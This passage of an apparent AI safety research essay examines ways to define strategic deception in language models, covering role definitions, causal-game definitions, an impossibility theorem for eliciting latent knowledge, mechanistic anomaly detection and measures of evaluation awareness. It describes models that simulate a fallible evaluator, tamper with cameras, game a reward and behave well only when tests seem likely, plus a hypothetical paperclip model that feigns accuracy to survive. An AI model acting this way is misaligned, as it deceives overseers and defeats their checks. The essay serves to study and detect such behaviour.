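By this definition, a model isn't strategically deceptive if nothing in it fills the role. That is probably right for Santos-Grueiro's altered Llama model, which didn't need Y. But it would be wrong if the theory behind the definition were mistaken. Suppose that models plan deceptive messages using a single state that combines what is true with what the listener should hear. Then nothing would separately fill X and Z, and a strict reading of the definition would classify every deceptive model as not strategically deceptive.

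A safety definition can count a model as deceptive if *some* states fill the role, even if more than one set of states does. It doesn't need to name a particular state, so it avoids a problem raised by Lewis's 1970 view that a term names nothing if more than one set of things fits the theory. That view would be a problem for neural networks, because researchers have already found many directions that can each control refusal, and many circuits that each explain the same behaviour. Lewis also allowed that different physical states might fill the role of pain in humans and in another species, and the same could be true of X in two differently built models.

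Having several candidates for X causes trouble when they disagree. The network's activations may carry the information that a bridge design is unsafe, while the character the model is playing reasons and acts as though the design were safe. Telling the user that the design is safe then conflicts with X if X is the information in the activations, but not if X is the character's working assumption. The character's assumption fits the definition better as written, because the definition requires X to guide what the model does. A developer who thinks the network's information should count would have to change that requirement.

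A state can also fill a role imperfectly. Lewis's 1972 paper allows a word like "pain" to refer to a state that fits most, but not all, of what people say about pain. In Taraz and colleagues' simulated company, the agents that talked themselves out of their doubts are borderline in this way, because they had something like X only at first.

Counting how many lines of the definition a model meets is a poor way to settle such cases, because some lines matter more than others and some depend on others. A failed attempt to fool the listener meets everything except the last part of the last line, but it is still alarming. A model that lacks Y fails the last three lines, because Z relies on Y and the last line requires all three states. A developer should decide which lines are essential before seeing the results, because a developer with a model ready to sell can easily find a reason to excuse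 it.

### Putnam's water and deception by example

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that people can refer to a substance through samples of it. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is made of something else, which he called XYZ. In 1750, nobody could have distinguished XYZ from water. Putnam thought that the English word "water" still applied only to H₂O then, because people used it for whatever was the same liquid as the samples around them. They had fixed the word's meaning before they knew the chemistry of water.

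A similar definition of deception would start from agreed cases, such as the portfolio model's false report. Another case would be deceptive if it shared the mechanism that makes the agreed cases misleading, whatever that turns out to be. Requiring the shared mechanism to be the one that misleads helps to exclude other things the agreed cases have in common, such as being in English.

The samples may not all have the same mechanism. Putnam didn't require every sample to be pure, as long as most share a hidden structure. Suppose researchers collect 100 cases, and 80 turn out to involve planning around a listener's beliefs, while the other 20 are honest mistakes and trained reflexes. "Deception" then refers to the planning, and the researchers can discard the other 20 as mislabelled. If the cases instead split 40, 35 and 25 among three mechanisms, none has a majority. Putnam's example of a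 word without a single hidden structure is "jade", which refers to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Natarajan and colleagues' advice to train a probe for each type of deception would suit a property like jade. Putnam also thought that, with too many hidden structures, surface characteristics would decide what a word applies to. For deception, that would mean defining it by behaviour again. Researchers can't yet tell which situation they are in, because they can label so few cases confidently.

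Researchers can make more samples by training models to deceive. An artificial sample can still be a real one, just as water that a chemist makes from hydrogen and oxygen is still water. But deliberate training may produce a different mechanism from the one that would arise on its own. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may learn little more than a response to that name. If every sample came from training like this, what they shared might be a product of the training method, and a detector built on them could miss a model that had learned to deceive without such training. To check for this, researchers could use the same method to train other models to keep a harmless secret, such as a favourite colour. If the supposed mechanism of deception appeared in those models too, it would be the wrong one. Anthropic calls its own auditing test a toy model of misalignment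 and is cautious about the results for a similar reason.

The problem is worse when a new mechanism has the same effect. XYZ quenches thirst as well as water does, but on Putnam's account it isn't water. Likewise, a future model that misled people by a new mechanism wouldn't count as deceptive. Chemists have good reasons to care what a liquid is made of, but developers care mostly about what a mechanism does, so "poison" would be a better model for their definitions than "water". Arsenic and cyanide work in different ways, but both are poisons because they can sicken or kill people. The system in Soares's story, which evades its reviewers by solving a problem about graphs, might share no mechanism with any sample of deception. Adding it to the samples afterwards would help with similar systems but not with the next new mechanism.

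### Whether a deferred definition is empty

If we define "physical" by a finished physics, nobody today knows what the definition covers. This old objection is half of Hempel's dilemma, and it also applies to a promise to define deception later. If a company claimed that its model was safe because it wouldn't count as deceptive under a mature science, nobody could check the claim, and the company itself would have no reason to believe it. Wentworth's plan avoids this problem because it is a research programme that isn't meant to classify today's models.

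The objection is much weaker against role definitions. When Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, it stood for whatever in the reproductive cells determines inherited characteristics, and he deliberately left open what that was. Biologists could still predict that if both parents carry one copy of a recessive gene, about a quarter of their offspring will show the trait. They also worked out the order of genes along chromosomes decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The role was specific enough to be useful because it connected genes to things people could count, such as peas. Nothing turned out to fill the role exactly, and biologists still disagree about which stretches of DNA to call a gene.

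Role definitions of deception can also be empty if they are too unspecific. "Whatever causes deceptive behaviour" leaves the cause to be discovered later, but it adds nothing to a definition by behaviour. The definition with X, Y and Z is more informative because we can use it to predict which changes would make a model stop misleading someone.

### Whether the science will arrive in time

Amodei acknowledged in 2025 that interpretability might come too late. A scan that took five to ten years to develop would arrive between 2030 and 2035, but he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and warned that systems that help build their successors could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control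 them. He therefore wants companies to slow down, and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it to advance alignment. Interpretability is one of four areas he expects to benefit from the time, according to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

The time gained so far is short. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Six weeks is about 2% of five years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks that very low risk would require many years of slowdown. Defining one property well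 should take less time, but nobody has a reliable forecast of how long.

AI systems might speed up the science. Wentworth expects to hand some of the work to AI if powerful systems arrive soon, but thinks human understanding would remain the main limit, because people would still have to distinguish real progress from work that only looks plausible. Definitions are particularly hard to check. A computer can check a proof, but people would have to judge whether an AI system's new definition of deception captured what they were worried about, and they might suspect that same system of deceiving them.

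Amodei's other reply is that the race isn't all or nothing, because every advance in interpretability makes it easier to find problems. That seems right, but it helps only if people can recognise the problems they find, so they need a definition to use in the meantime.

### Definitions with a date and conditions for revision

A developer could adopt a definition as a dated version and state in advance what would lead to a new one. The metre has worked like this. From 1889 it was defined by a single example, the length of a particular metal bar. In 1960 it became a set number of wavelengths of light from krypton, and in 1983 the distance light travels in a set fraction of a second. People could measure lengths under every version, and each new definition agreed closely with the one before.

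A version for strategic deception might look like this:

| Part | Possible entry for December 2026 | What would require a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The role of X, Y and Z | A confirmed case of planned deception that doesn't fit the role |
| States that can fill the role | Directions in the activations that keep working on new subjects | A state of another kind that clearly affects a model's messages |
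| Sample cases | Transcripts, with the reasons for each label | Evidence that the samples have several mechanisms |
| Measure | Change the model's information about the subject, the listener and the stakes | Another measure that disagrees in more than 5% of cases |
| Scope | Language models that do much of their reasoning in text | A model that does most of its reasoning in activations |

The role would usually stay the same when the other entries changed, which partly answers the worry that a developer who keeps adopting the latest definition could end up guarding against something else. If a new tool's "deception" label no longer had anything to do with what listeners conclude, the developer could compare the label with the role and see that it now meant something different.

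A version of a definition doesn't have to be perfect. Wentworth points out that choosing by an approximate measure is fairly safe if the approximation holds everywhere. Suppose a developer scores models for honesty from 0 to 1, and every score is within 0.1 of the truth. The model with the highest score is then at most 0.2 less honest than the most honest one, because its score can be at most 0.1 too high and the other's at most 0.1 too low. But if the scores are exactly right for 99 models and far too high for one, the developer may well choose that one. A condition for revision should therefore depend on how bad the worst errors are as well as on how common errors are.

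Developers could abuse this flexibility. A company whose model failed under one version of the definition would be tempted to claim, just before the release date, that the version was faulty. It could guard against this by publishing the conditions for changing the definition beforehand, testing each model under both the old and the new version, and retesting earlier models after every change. Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and those evaluators could check that the company had taken these steps. He argued in 2025 that the law shouldn't yet require companies to scan their models, because it wasn't clear what lawmakers should require. A definition marked with its date would give them something specific to require, although they would also need a quick way to replace it.

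Of the three kinds of deferral, only a promise gives researchers no way to judge present models, whether or not it comes with a date. With a definition by examples, researchers can conclude that a model has the property if they understand the mechanism in some of the examples and find it in that model. If they don't find it, the model may still have the property through a different mechanism. A role definition is the most useful today, because researchers can change what they tell a model and check whether its messages change as the role predicts. If the messages do, the developer has a reason to hold the model back before anyone has found X, Y or Z. If they don't, the message being tested was probably not strategic deception, provided that the model believed what the researchers told it and didn't recognise the experiment as a test.

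## Mathematical definitions and definitions by departure from normal operation

A role definition still relies on phrases such as "what the listener will conclude", and researchers have to decide when those phrases apply to a network. Mathematical definitions replace such phrases with conditions on probabilities and choices. Definitions by departure from normal operation treat an output as suspect if the model produced it differently from outputs that developers already trust, without describing deception. Neither of these two kinds refers to features or circuits, and in principle neither depends on a later science for its terms, so either might avoid both incompleteness and indeterminacy.

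### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent knows, what it decides and what it is rewarded for. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow from one fact to another means the first influences the second. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent knows the fact when it decides.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather. The system reads reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so in a diagram of the example, arrows run from these three measurements to its answer. Sunshine influences the measurements, but nobody measures it, and no arrow runs from sunshine to the answer or the reward. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but they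 have nothing to check an answer about sunshine against.

A variable that someone can't observe directly is latent for that person. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An AI system may know more than its developers about something latent for them, because it has more data or because it draws better conclusions from the same data.

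The diagram includes probabilities, for example that the temperature averages 10 degrees. Researchers can represent a change in the world by altering one part of the diagram and leaving the rest alone. They might raise the average to 20 degrees to represent reports from a hotter country, or set the wind gauge to always read zero to represent a jam. They can then calculate which answers would be best after the change.

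### Deception as a condition on choices

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, use diagrams with several agents to define deception. They define belief and intention by what an agent would do in other circumstances:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false.
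- An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so it would have acted differently had the effect been certain anyway.
- One agent deceives another about a false statement if it intends to bring about the other's decision, the other believes the statement, and it doesn't believe the statement itself.

They apply this to a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. Its enemy sees only that choice, and wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

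Suppose the enemy attacks only armies that retreat. A weak army then gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. The enemy therefore never attacks. It would attack if it knew the army was weak, so by this definition it believes that the army is strong. If the enemy had been certain not to attack, a weak army would have retreated and got 3 points, so it defends in order to influence the enemy. The army defends whether it is strong or weak, so it doesn't count as believing that it is strong. All the conditions hold, so the weak army deceives its enemy.

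The definition correctly excludes honest accidents. If a submarine sends the true location of a minefield and noise garbles the message, the sender hasn't deceived anyone, because the sender didn't intend the false belief. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball in isn't deceiving anyone either, because the umpire believes the call. Santos-Grueiro's altered Llama model wouldn't count as deceiving its testers, since it would presumably give the same trained response even if they had already decided to release it.

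But the definition is broader than Thormann's in one respect, because the deceiver doesn't have to believe that the statement is false, only lack the belief that it is true. A salesman who promises that a car is sound without having checked would count as deceiving the buyer. That seems right for safety purposes, because a model that assures its developers that a safeguard works, without regard for whether it does, is nearly as dangerous as one that lies about it.

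In a game, researchers can work out what the agents would have done if they had known something else. With a real model, they have to give the model that knowledge and check that the model accepted it. Højmark and colleagues faced this difficulty with o3. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's behaviour may not be enough to identify its beliefs and intentions.

### Honesty and truth

Friedl and colleagues define honesty by the agent's own picture of the world instead. They assume that the agent has a causal model of its environment, which may be wrong. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the answer that the agent's own model makes most probable. If someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is honest when

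P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

Here P_A stands for the agent's own probabilities and o for what it observes. An agent is honest if it would meet this condition under every possible change to its environment, not only in its training environment.

A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest mistake for lack of information. A referee who wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes, and so ignores their accurate reports, will also sometimes make an honest mistake, but because of a faulty model of the world.

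The definition is precise but narrower than what people usually mean by honesty. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, rain 0.35 and fog 0.25 counts as honest if it answers "sunny", although it thinks the day is probably not sunny. Friedl and colleagues chose this reading of the question deliberately and note that other readings would need other definitions. The definition also covers only direct answers to questions about the value of a variable. The agents in Taraz and colleagues' simulated company that misled coworkers with true statements could have counted as honest under it.

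Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable AI system to report its own beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced it in 2021. An obvious approach is to reward true answers wherever developers can check them. Friedl and colleagues give this approach some support by proving that, under certain assumptions, a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This leaves open what the agent will do where nobody can check.

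### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues call an agent an evaluation simulator if it gives whatever answer its evaluator would consider correct. The evaluator can be a person or an automatic process. Their main theorem concerns an agent that developers train under a limited set of conditions. Suppose that:

1. the agent earns its reward by giving the answer that the evaluator considers most likely;
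2. the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions;
3. the evaluator does make mistakes under at least one other possible condition;
4. the training strategy is indifferent between agents that earn the highest possible reward under the training conditions.

Then the training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

"Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, the training could produce any of those agents. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. The second premise implies that the same answers are best for both goals throughout training, so an agent that aims to match the evaluator earns the highest possible reward. The fourth premise then implies that the training may produce this agent. The third implies that the evaluator gets an answer wrong in some condition, and there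 the agent will repeat the mistake even though it knows better.

For example, suppose that a day is sunny exactly when it is dry, and that the evaluator judges sunshine from the rain gauge. In 1,000 training reports from stations with working gauges, the evaluator is always right. The system then moves to a station where the gauge is blocked and reads zero every day. The system knows this but the evaluator doesn't. The next 1,000 days include 600 sunny days and 400 wet ones. The system uses temperature and wind to recognise 350 of the wet days, and mistakes the other 50 for sunny days.

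| | Answers the evaluator approves | True answers | Answers that match the system's own best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent, training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation simulator, training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest agent, blocked gauge | 650 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation simulator, blocked gauge | 1,000 | 600 | 650 |

During training, the two agents give indistinguishable answers. At the new station, the simulator answers "sunny" every day, including 350 days when it has concluded that the sun isn't shining.

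Adding the blocked gauge to the training data would make things worse if the evaluator still didn't know about it, because the honest agent would lose 350 points for being right. A companion theorem covers this case. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest reward is dishonest. Unpredictable mistakes do less damage because the agent can't gain by imitating them.

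A more realistic case is a system trained to judge whether code is correct. An engineer may label every training example correctly and still miss a subtle flaw in code written to fool reviewers. Given such code, the trained system might report the flaw, or it might predict that the engineer would approve the code.

### Which training strategies it covers

The theorem applies to any strategy that scores answers with a fallible evaluator and gives developers no other reason to expect an honest agent. More data of the same kind doesn't help, and a better evaluator doesn't help either if it still makes mistakes somewhere outside the training conditions.

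Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee honesty. This summary is a little broader than the theorem, because of the fourth premise. Among networks that score equally well, ordinary training favours those that are easier to learn. If developers had good evidence that honest reporting was easier to learn than simulating the evaluator, their strategy wouldn't be indifferent, even though it depended only on behaviour. In a toy problem where simulating the evaluator was no easier to learn than honest reporting, ordinary training might well produce an honest agent. Nobody knows which would be easier for a very capable model to learn.

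The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that use information about the inside of the network, and Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability as future work. It rules out a guarantee that training will succeed but doesn't give the probability of failure, and a developer might accept a strategy that produced an honest agent 99 times in 100.

Economists have ways of getting honest answers from people whose goals they can't change. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. This works because bidders stand to win the object. But developers want a system that answers honestly even when no reward depends on the answer, so they have to shape the system's goals.

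### Finding the diagram in a network

The definition of honesty requires the agent's own probabilities. A real network doesn't come with a diagram, so someone has to specify which of its computations count as its model of the world.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that acts close to optimally however the environment changes must have learned a nearly accurate causal model. This suggests that very capable systems have beliefs worth asking about, but it doesn't show where in the network those beliefs are. Developers could skip the search and assume that the agent's probabilities match the true ones. But they are asking about latent variables because they don't know the true probabilities, so the assumption wouldn't give them the answer.

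Inferring the agent's beliefs from its answers would not distinguish the evaluation simulator from an honest agent that trusts the gauge, because both give the same answers at the station with the blocked gauge. A probe for beliefs would need labels for what the agent believes, and Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that a complicated enough mapping could find almost any causal model in almost any network. The mathematics is exact once researchers have a diagram, but the definition is indeterminate for present models until there is a rule for getting one.

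Mathematical definitions can also be incomplete. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, but acknowledge that real systems may not. If an AI system that tracked the weather had no variable for sunshine, only one for some mixture of light, humidity and air pressure, it would be unclear what an honest answer about sunshine was. Nobody would know to ask about a danger that the system represented in terms no person had thought of, so it would never come up.

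### Flagging results that arise in an unusual way

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced a result in the normal way, without asking the model anything. Christiano proposed it in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge). Developers first collect cases in which a model's results look good and actually are good. They then find an explanation of how the model's computation produces those results. When a new result looks good, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it, and flag it if it doesn't.

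This method looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. It may therefore flag an ordinary request that the model handles in a strange way, and pass a strange request that it handles as usual. For example, a language model writing a story could have a character give the same wrong answer to a factual question either because the model can't answer it correctly or because it is portraying a character who wouldn't know the answer.

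Christiano hopes that software could find the explanations automatically. Nobody would then have to read them or translate them into human concepts, which gives the method its best chance of avoiding incompleteness. For example, if a model recognised tests by signs that have no name, developers could still notice that a different computation had produced its latest answer.

### The tampered camera

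In Christiano's example, a diamond sits in a vault and a model predicts what the cameras there will show. When the cameras can be trusted, they show a diamond because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose the model evaluates a plan in which a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. It predicts the same picture, but the picture no longer comes from one stable object. If the thief instead feeds a false image to the camera, the picture doesn't depend on light from the diamond. In both cases, the cameras show a diamond for a reason other than the normal one. Christiano suggests that if the diamond kept appearing on camera for the normal reason, we could define whatever the thief did as not stealing it.

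Something like this has happened with a real camera. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, Neyman describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

A real explanation would probably combine many reasons, and the trusted data might include a few unnoticed bad cases. Christiano therefore proposes choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of bad cases. The method considers every set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted results, and flags a new result if any of those sets fails to explain it, so nobody has to identify which reasons are bad.

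Suppose the diamond appeared safe in the trusted cases for three reasons, and ε is 0.5%. Each set of reasons must then explain at least 99.5% of the cases:

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Can a set leave it out? | A new case with this reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 90% | No, only 10% would remain | Passes |
| A lock stopped a thief | 9.8% | No, only 90.2% would remain | Passes |
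| Someone tampered with the camera | 0.2% | Yes, 99.8% would remain | Flagged |
| The AI system invented a new defence | 0% | Yes, 100% would remain | Flagged |

The method detects the tampering without needing a definition of tampering, but it also flags the new defence, which the owner may have wanted.

If ε is too large, the method raises false alarms. Suppose a model has a thousand mechanisms for predicting a stable picture, each responsible for 0.1% of the trusted cases. All of them fall below the 0.5% threshold, so the method would flag every new result. Christiano considers these false alarms manageable because developers could choose a smaller ε. They would then need trusted data with correspondingly fewer bad cases.

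### Tests on quirky language models

Researchers at EleutherAI, an AI research group, have tested simple versions of the idea on models with two known ways of working. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes these "quirky" models, which they trained in 2023. The models were trained to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". The rule sometimes gave the right answer anyway. The researchers tried to detect when a model was using the rule, without labelled examples of it doing so.

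A detector could do well at this from the name alone. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for accurate characters and 16 for unreliable ones. The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the accurate names. The test data contained hard questions with names the detectors hadn't seen, which made detection harder on nearly every task.

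One typical detector measured how far a new example's activations were from the average activations on trusted examples, allowing for how much activations normally vary. The scores below are read like those for deception probes, with unreliable cases in place of deceptive ones, so 0.5 is again chance. The averages cover all the detectors, and the best results come from whichever detector turned out to work best.

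| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection was often perfect for arithmetic and close to chance elsewhere, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Among the detectors trained only on trusted data, the best averaged 0.852 across tasks for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. Some of Llama's scores were low because it hardly learned the unreliable behaviour on those tasks. But it did learn that behaviour for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still missed it. The population data was also flawed, because the correct answers unintentionally shifted sharply between easy and hard questions.

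Detection worked about as well when the two kinds of character would have given the same answer as when their answers would have differed. The distance detector on Mistral scored 0.828 in the first case and 0.790 in the second. This is the most encouraging result for the method, because inspecting the answers could not have told the two kinds of character apart when they agreed. However, the detector may have recognised the type of name rather than the rule of thumb.

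These detectors also may not have been very mechanistic, since they measured how unusual the activations were rather than checking whether the same explanation still applied. Other detectors came closer to checking the explanation by estimating how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. They did worse overall, but sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activations gave no signal. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, none of the mechanistic methods in EleutherAI's experiments consistently beat baselines that used only activations.

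Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, for instance to choose which training examples a person should check, but that the evidence doesn't support relying on them when the stakes are high. Their models used a faulty rule of thumb in response to a simple trigger, so the results may not carry over to a model that is trying to avoid detection.

### Harmless novelty and familiar faults

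Defining danger as departure from the normal can count harmless things as dangerous, as any definition by exclusion can. A reader named Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, thought that in the typical important case, people want an AI system to do things for unusual reasons. A system that only ever succeeded in familiar ways would be much less useful.

How much false alarms matter depends on whether a person can tell them from real tampering. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 results involve a harmless new method, one involves tampering, and the detector flags all 21. If a person can tell them apart, they only have to review 21 results instead of 1,000. If nobody can, the owner must either reject all 21, including the 20 good ones, or risk accepting the bad one. The Alignment Research Center accepts that flagging unfamiliar situations for review may be enough to guard against a model that betrays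 its developers, but not for eliciting latent knowledge, where the difficult cases are the ones people can't judge.

Christiano's proposed remedy is to use more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If a new kind of defence keeps the diamond safe, the diamond still causes both readings, as in the trusted cases. Tampering produces the two readings through separate manipulations, so an explanation could account for each reading without attributing their agreement to the diamond. The method would look for the common cause of the two readings, and pass the new defence because that cause is still the diamond. The idea is sensible, but in 2022 it depended on details of the explanations that the Center hadn't worked out, and the Center had mostly put it on hold.

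The opposite problem arises when the trusted data already contains a fault. If tampering had caused 2% of the trusted results and the developers had chosen an ε of 0.5%, any set of reasons would have to include tampering, and the method would not flag it from then on. More careful data collection can reduce this risk for cameras, but it is less useful against a hidden goal that the model has had all along.

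Christiano describes a model that wants to make paperclips and predicts videos accurately during training because it expects accuracy to let it survive. Later, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Christiano hopes the method could still separate the two stages, because the model's answers depend on its beliefs about the videos during training and on what would help the rebellion later. More broadly, though, the model in both stages says whatever leads to more paperclips. If that counts as the normal reason for its answers, the later false predictions count as normal too.

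### What counts as the same explanation

The paperclip case shows that what counts as an anomaly depends on how detailed the explanation is. An explanation as broad as "the weights produced this output" covers everything a model does, so nothing would count as an anomaly, while one that listed every activation would fit only one input and make every other input an anomaly. A useful definition has to put two different locks in the same category and a tampered camera in another.

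The method also needs a rule for dividing an explanation into reasons. Christiano points out that choosing a set of reasons has to resemble choosing terms from a sum. If the boundaries between cases could be arbitrary, the method could find a set that explained nearly all the trusted results and still included whatever it was supposed to flag. Several explanations may also fit the trusted data equally well, as with Méloux and colleagues' circuits, and one might pass a result that another would flag.

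Christiano wrote in 2022 that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) didn't yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". The problem was still open in June 2026, when Mike Winer reported in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the agenda, that nobody had turned the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The definition is therefore still indeterminate. EleutherAI's measure, distance from the average, can be applied to present models, but only because it replaces "the same explanation" with "similar activations".

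### ARC's agenda in 2026

Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, directed readers to a critique by David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center. According to a comment under one of Matolcsi's posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, explaining everything a model does would take too much computation, so a method has to choose what to explain. The difficulty is that it would have to explain any scheming reliably, even if the scheming didn't affect the model's performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance. Someone who had returned to the Center wrote in a later comment that the Center had much clearer answers to most of the questions in 2026 than a year earlier.

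*Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the Alignment Research Center reorganised its research around the more concrete immediate goal of predicting a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random samples. Suppose a neuron receives random numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and outputs each number if it is positive and 0 otherwise. We could estimate its average output by running it on 100 of these numbers, with a typical error of about 0.06. Or we could calculate the average from the formula for the curve, which gives 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, without running the neuron.

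The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports an algorithm that does a similar calculation for whole networks. The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution at each layer in turn. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the Center's best algorithms were more accurate than sampling across a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. Their advantage was larger for rare events. With the computation needed for 10,000 samples, the method could sometimes estimate a probability of one in a million to within 30%, while the samples would probably not include the event at all.

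This matters for safety because a model might cause a catastrophe so rarely that no test would show it. The Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the weights and then train the model to reduce the estimate. If this worked, developers might not need a definition of deception, because a model that planned to betray them would have a high estimated probability of catastrophe whatever concepts it used in planning.

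So far, the results apply only to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Trained networks have structure that the calculation ignores. The Center plans to watch for that structure as training adds it, partly because results from cryptography suggest that a finished network's workings could be hidden from anyone who looked only at the weights. Winer acknowledges that the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure. The Center also has no clear definition of "mechanistic", although *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, presents the goal of matching random sampling as a possible basis for one.

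In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. The second, which he thinks is less likely than not, is that explaining what a neural network does isn't much harder than training it. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, so a developer couldn't plan on having the method in time. That isn't a reason to drop the project, since he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

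Even a perfect estimate would need a definition of catastrophe in the form of a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their consequences. Winer considers this definition the most neglected part of the agenda. If the function scored the world by what cameras showed, a model could get a good score by tampering with the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection could help by distinguishing a world that looks good on camera because it is good from one that only looks good. Winer treats this method as an optional part of the plan and reports that it is mostly on hold.

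## One property defined several ways: a model's awareness of being tested

Several laboratories now measure evaluation awareness, their usual term for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Figures published in 2026 range from 0.3% to 96%, partly because definitions, units and settings differ.

### Five definitions and a mistake for each

Researchers could define test awareness in at least five ways, and an invented case shows how each can fail:

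| Defined by | Counts as present if | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the model says | Its answer or written reasoning mentions that this may be a test | A model learned in training to start all its reasoning with "this may be a test", even with real customers. It counts as aware, although the phrase has nothing to do with its situation. |
| Change in behaviour | It acts differently in tests and in real use on the same kind of task | A travel company's test questions are tidier than its customers' questions. The model makes more mistakes with untidy ones, so it counts as aware. |
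| A probe | Its activations score above a cut-off along a direction for tests | A teacher wants help with writing a physics exam. The probe responds to the topic, so the model counts as aware. |
| A role | Signs of a test cause a state that changes what it chooses | A model works out that a request for a forged prescription is a test, and refuses as it would refuse anyone. The state changes nothing, so the model counts as unaware. |
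| A causal model of the agent | The agent's own probabilities make "this is a test" more likely than not | A model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test and behaves well just in case. It counts as unaware. |

An example shows why the last case matters. Suppose a model gains 1 point by misbehaving in real use and loses 10 points by misbehaving in a test. If p is the probability of a test, misbehaving earns (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p points on average, which is negative whenever p is above about 9%. At 20% the model therefore behaves well, but it would misbehave if it were sure that nobody was testing it. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of belief, which depends on what an agent would do if it knew the truth, this model believes that it is in a test. Two mathematical definitions therefore give opposite answers about whether the same model believes it is being tested.

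### What models say about tests

Anthropic calls test awareness "verbalized" when a model's response or reasoning explicitly mentions being in an evaluation. By this standard, awareness seems to be growing. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026).

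Considering whether a situation is a test is weaker than concluding that it is one, and a careful model might consider the possibility routinely. To interpret the 96%, we would need to know how often the same model considers it in real use.

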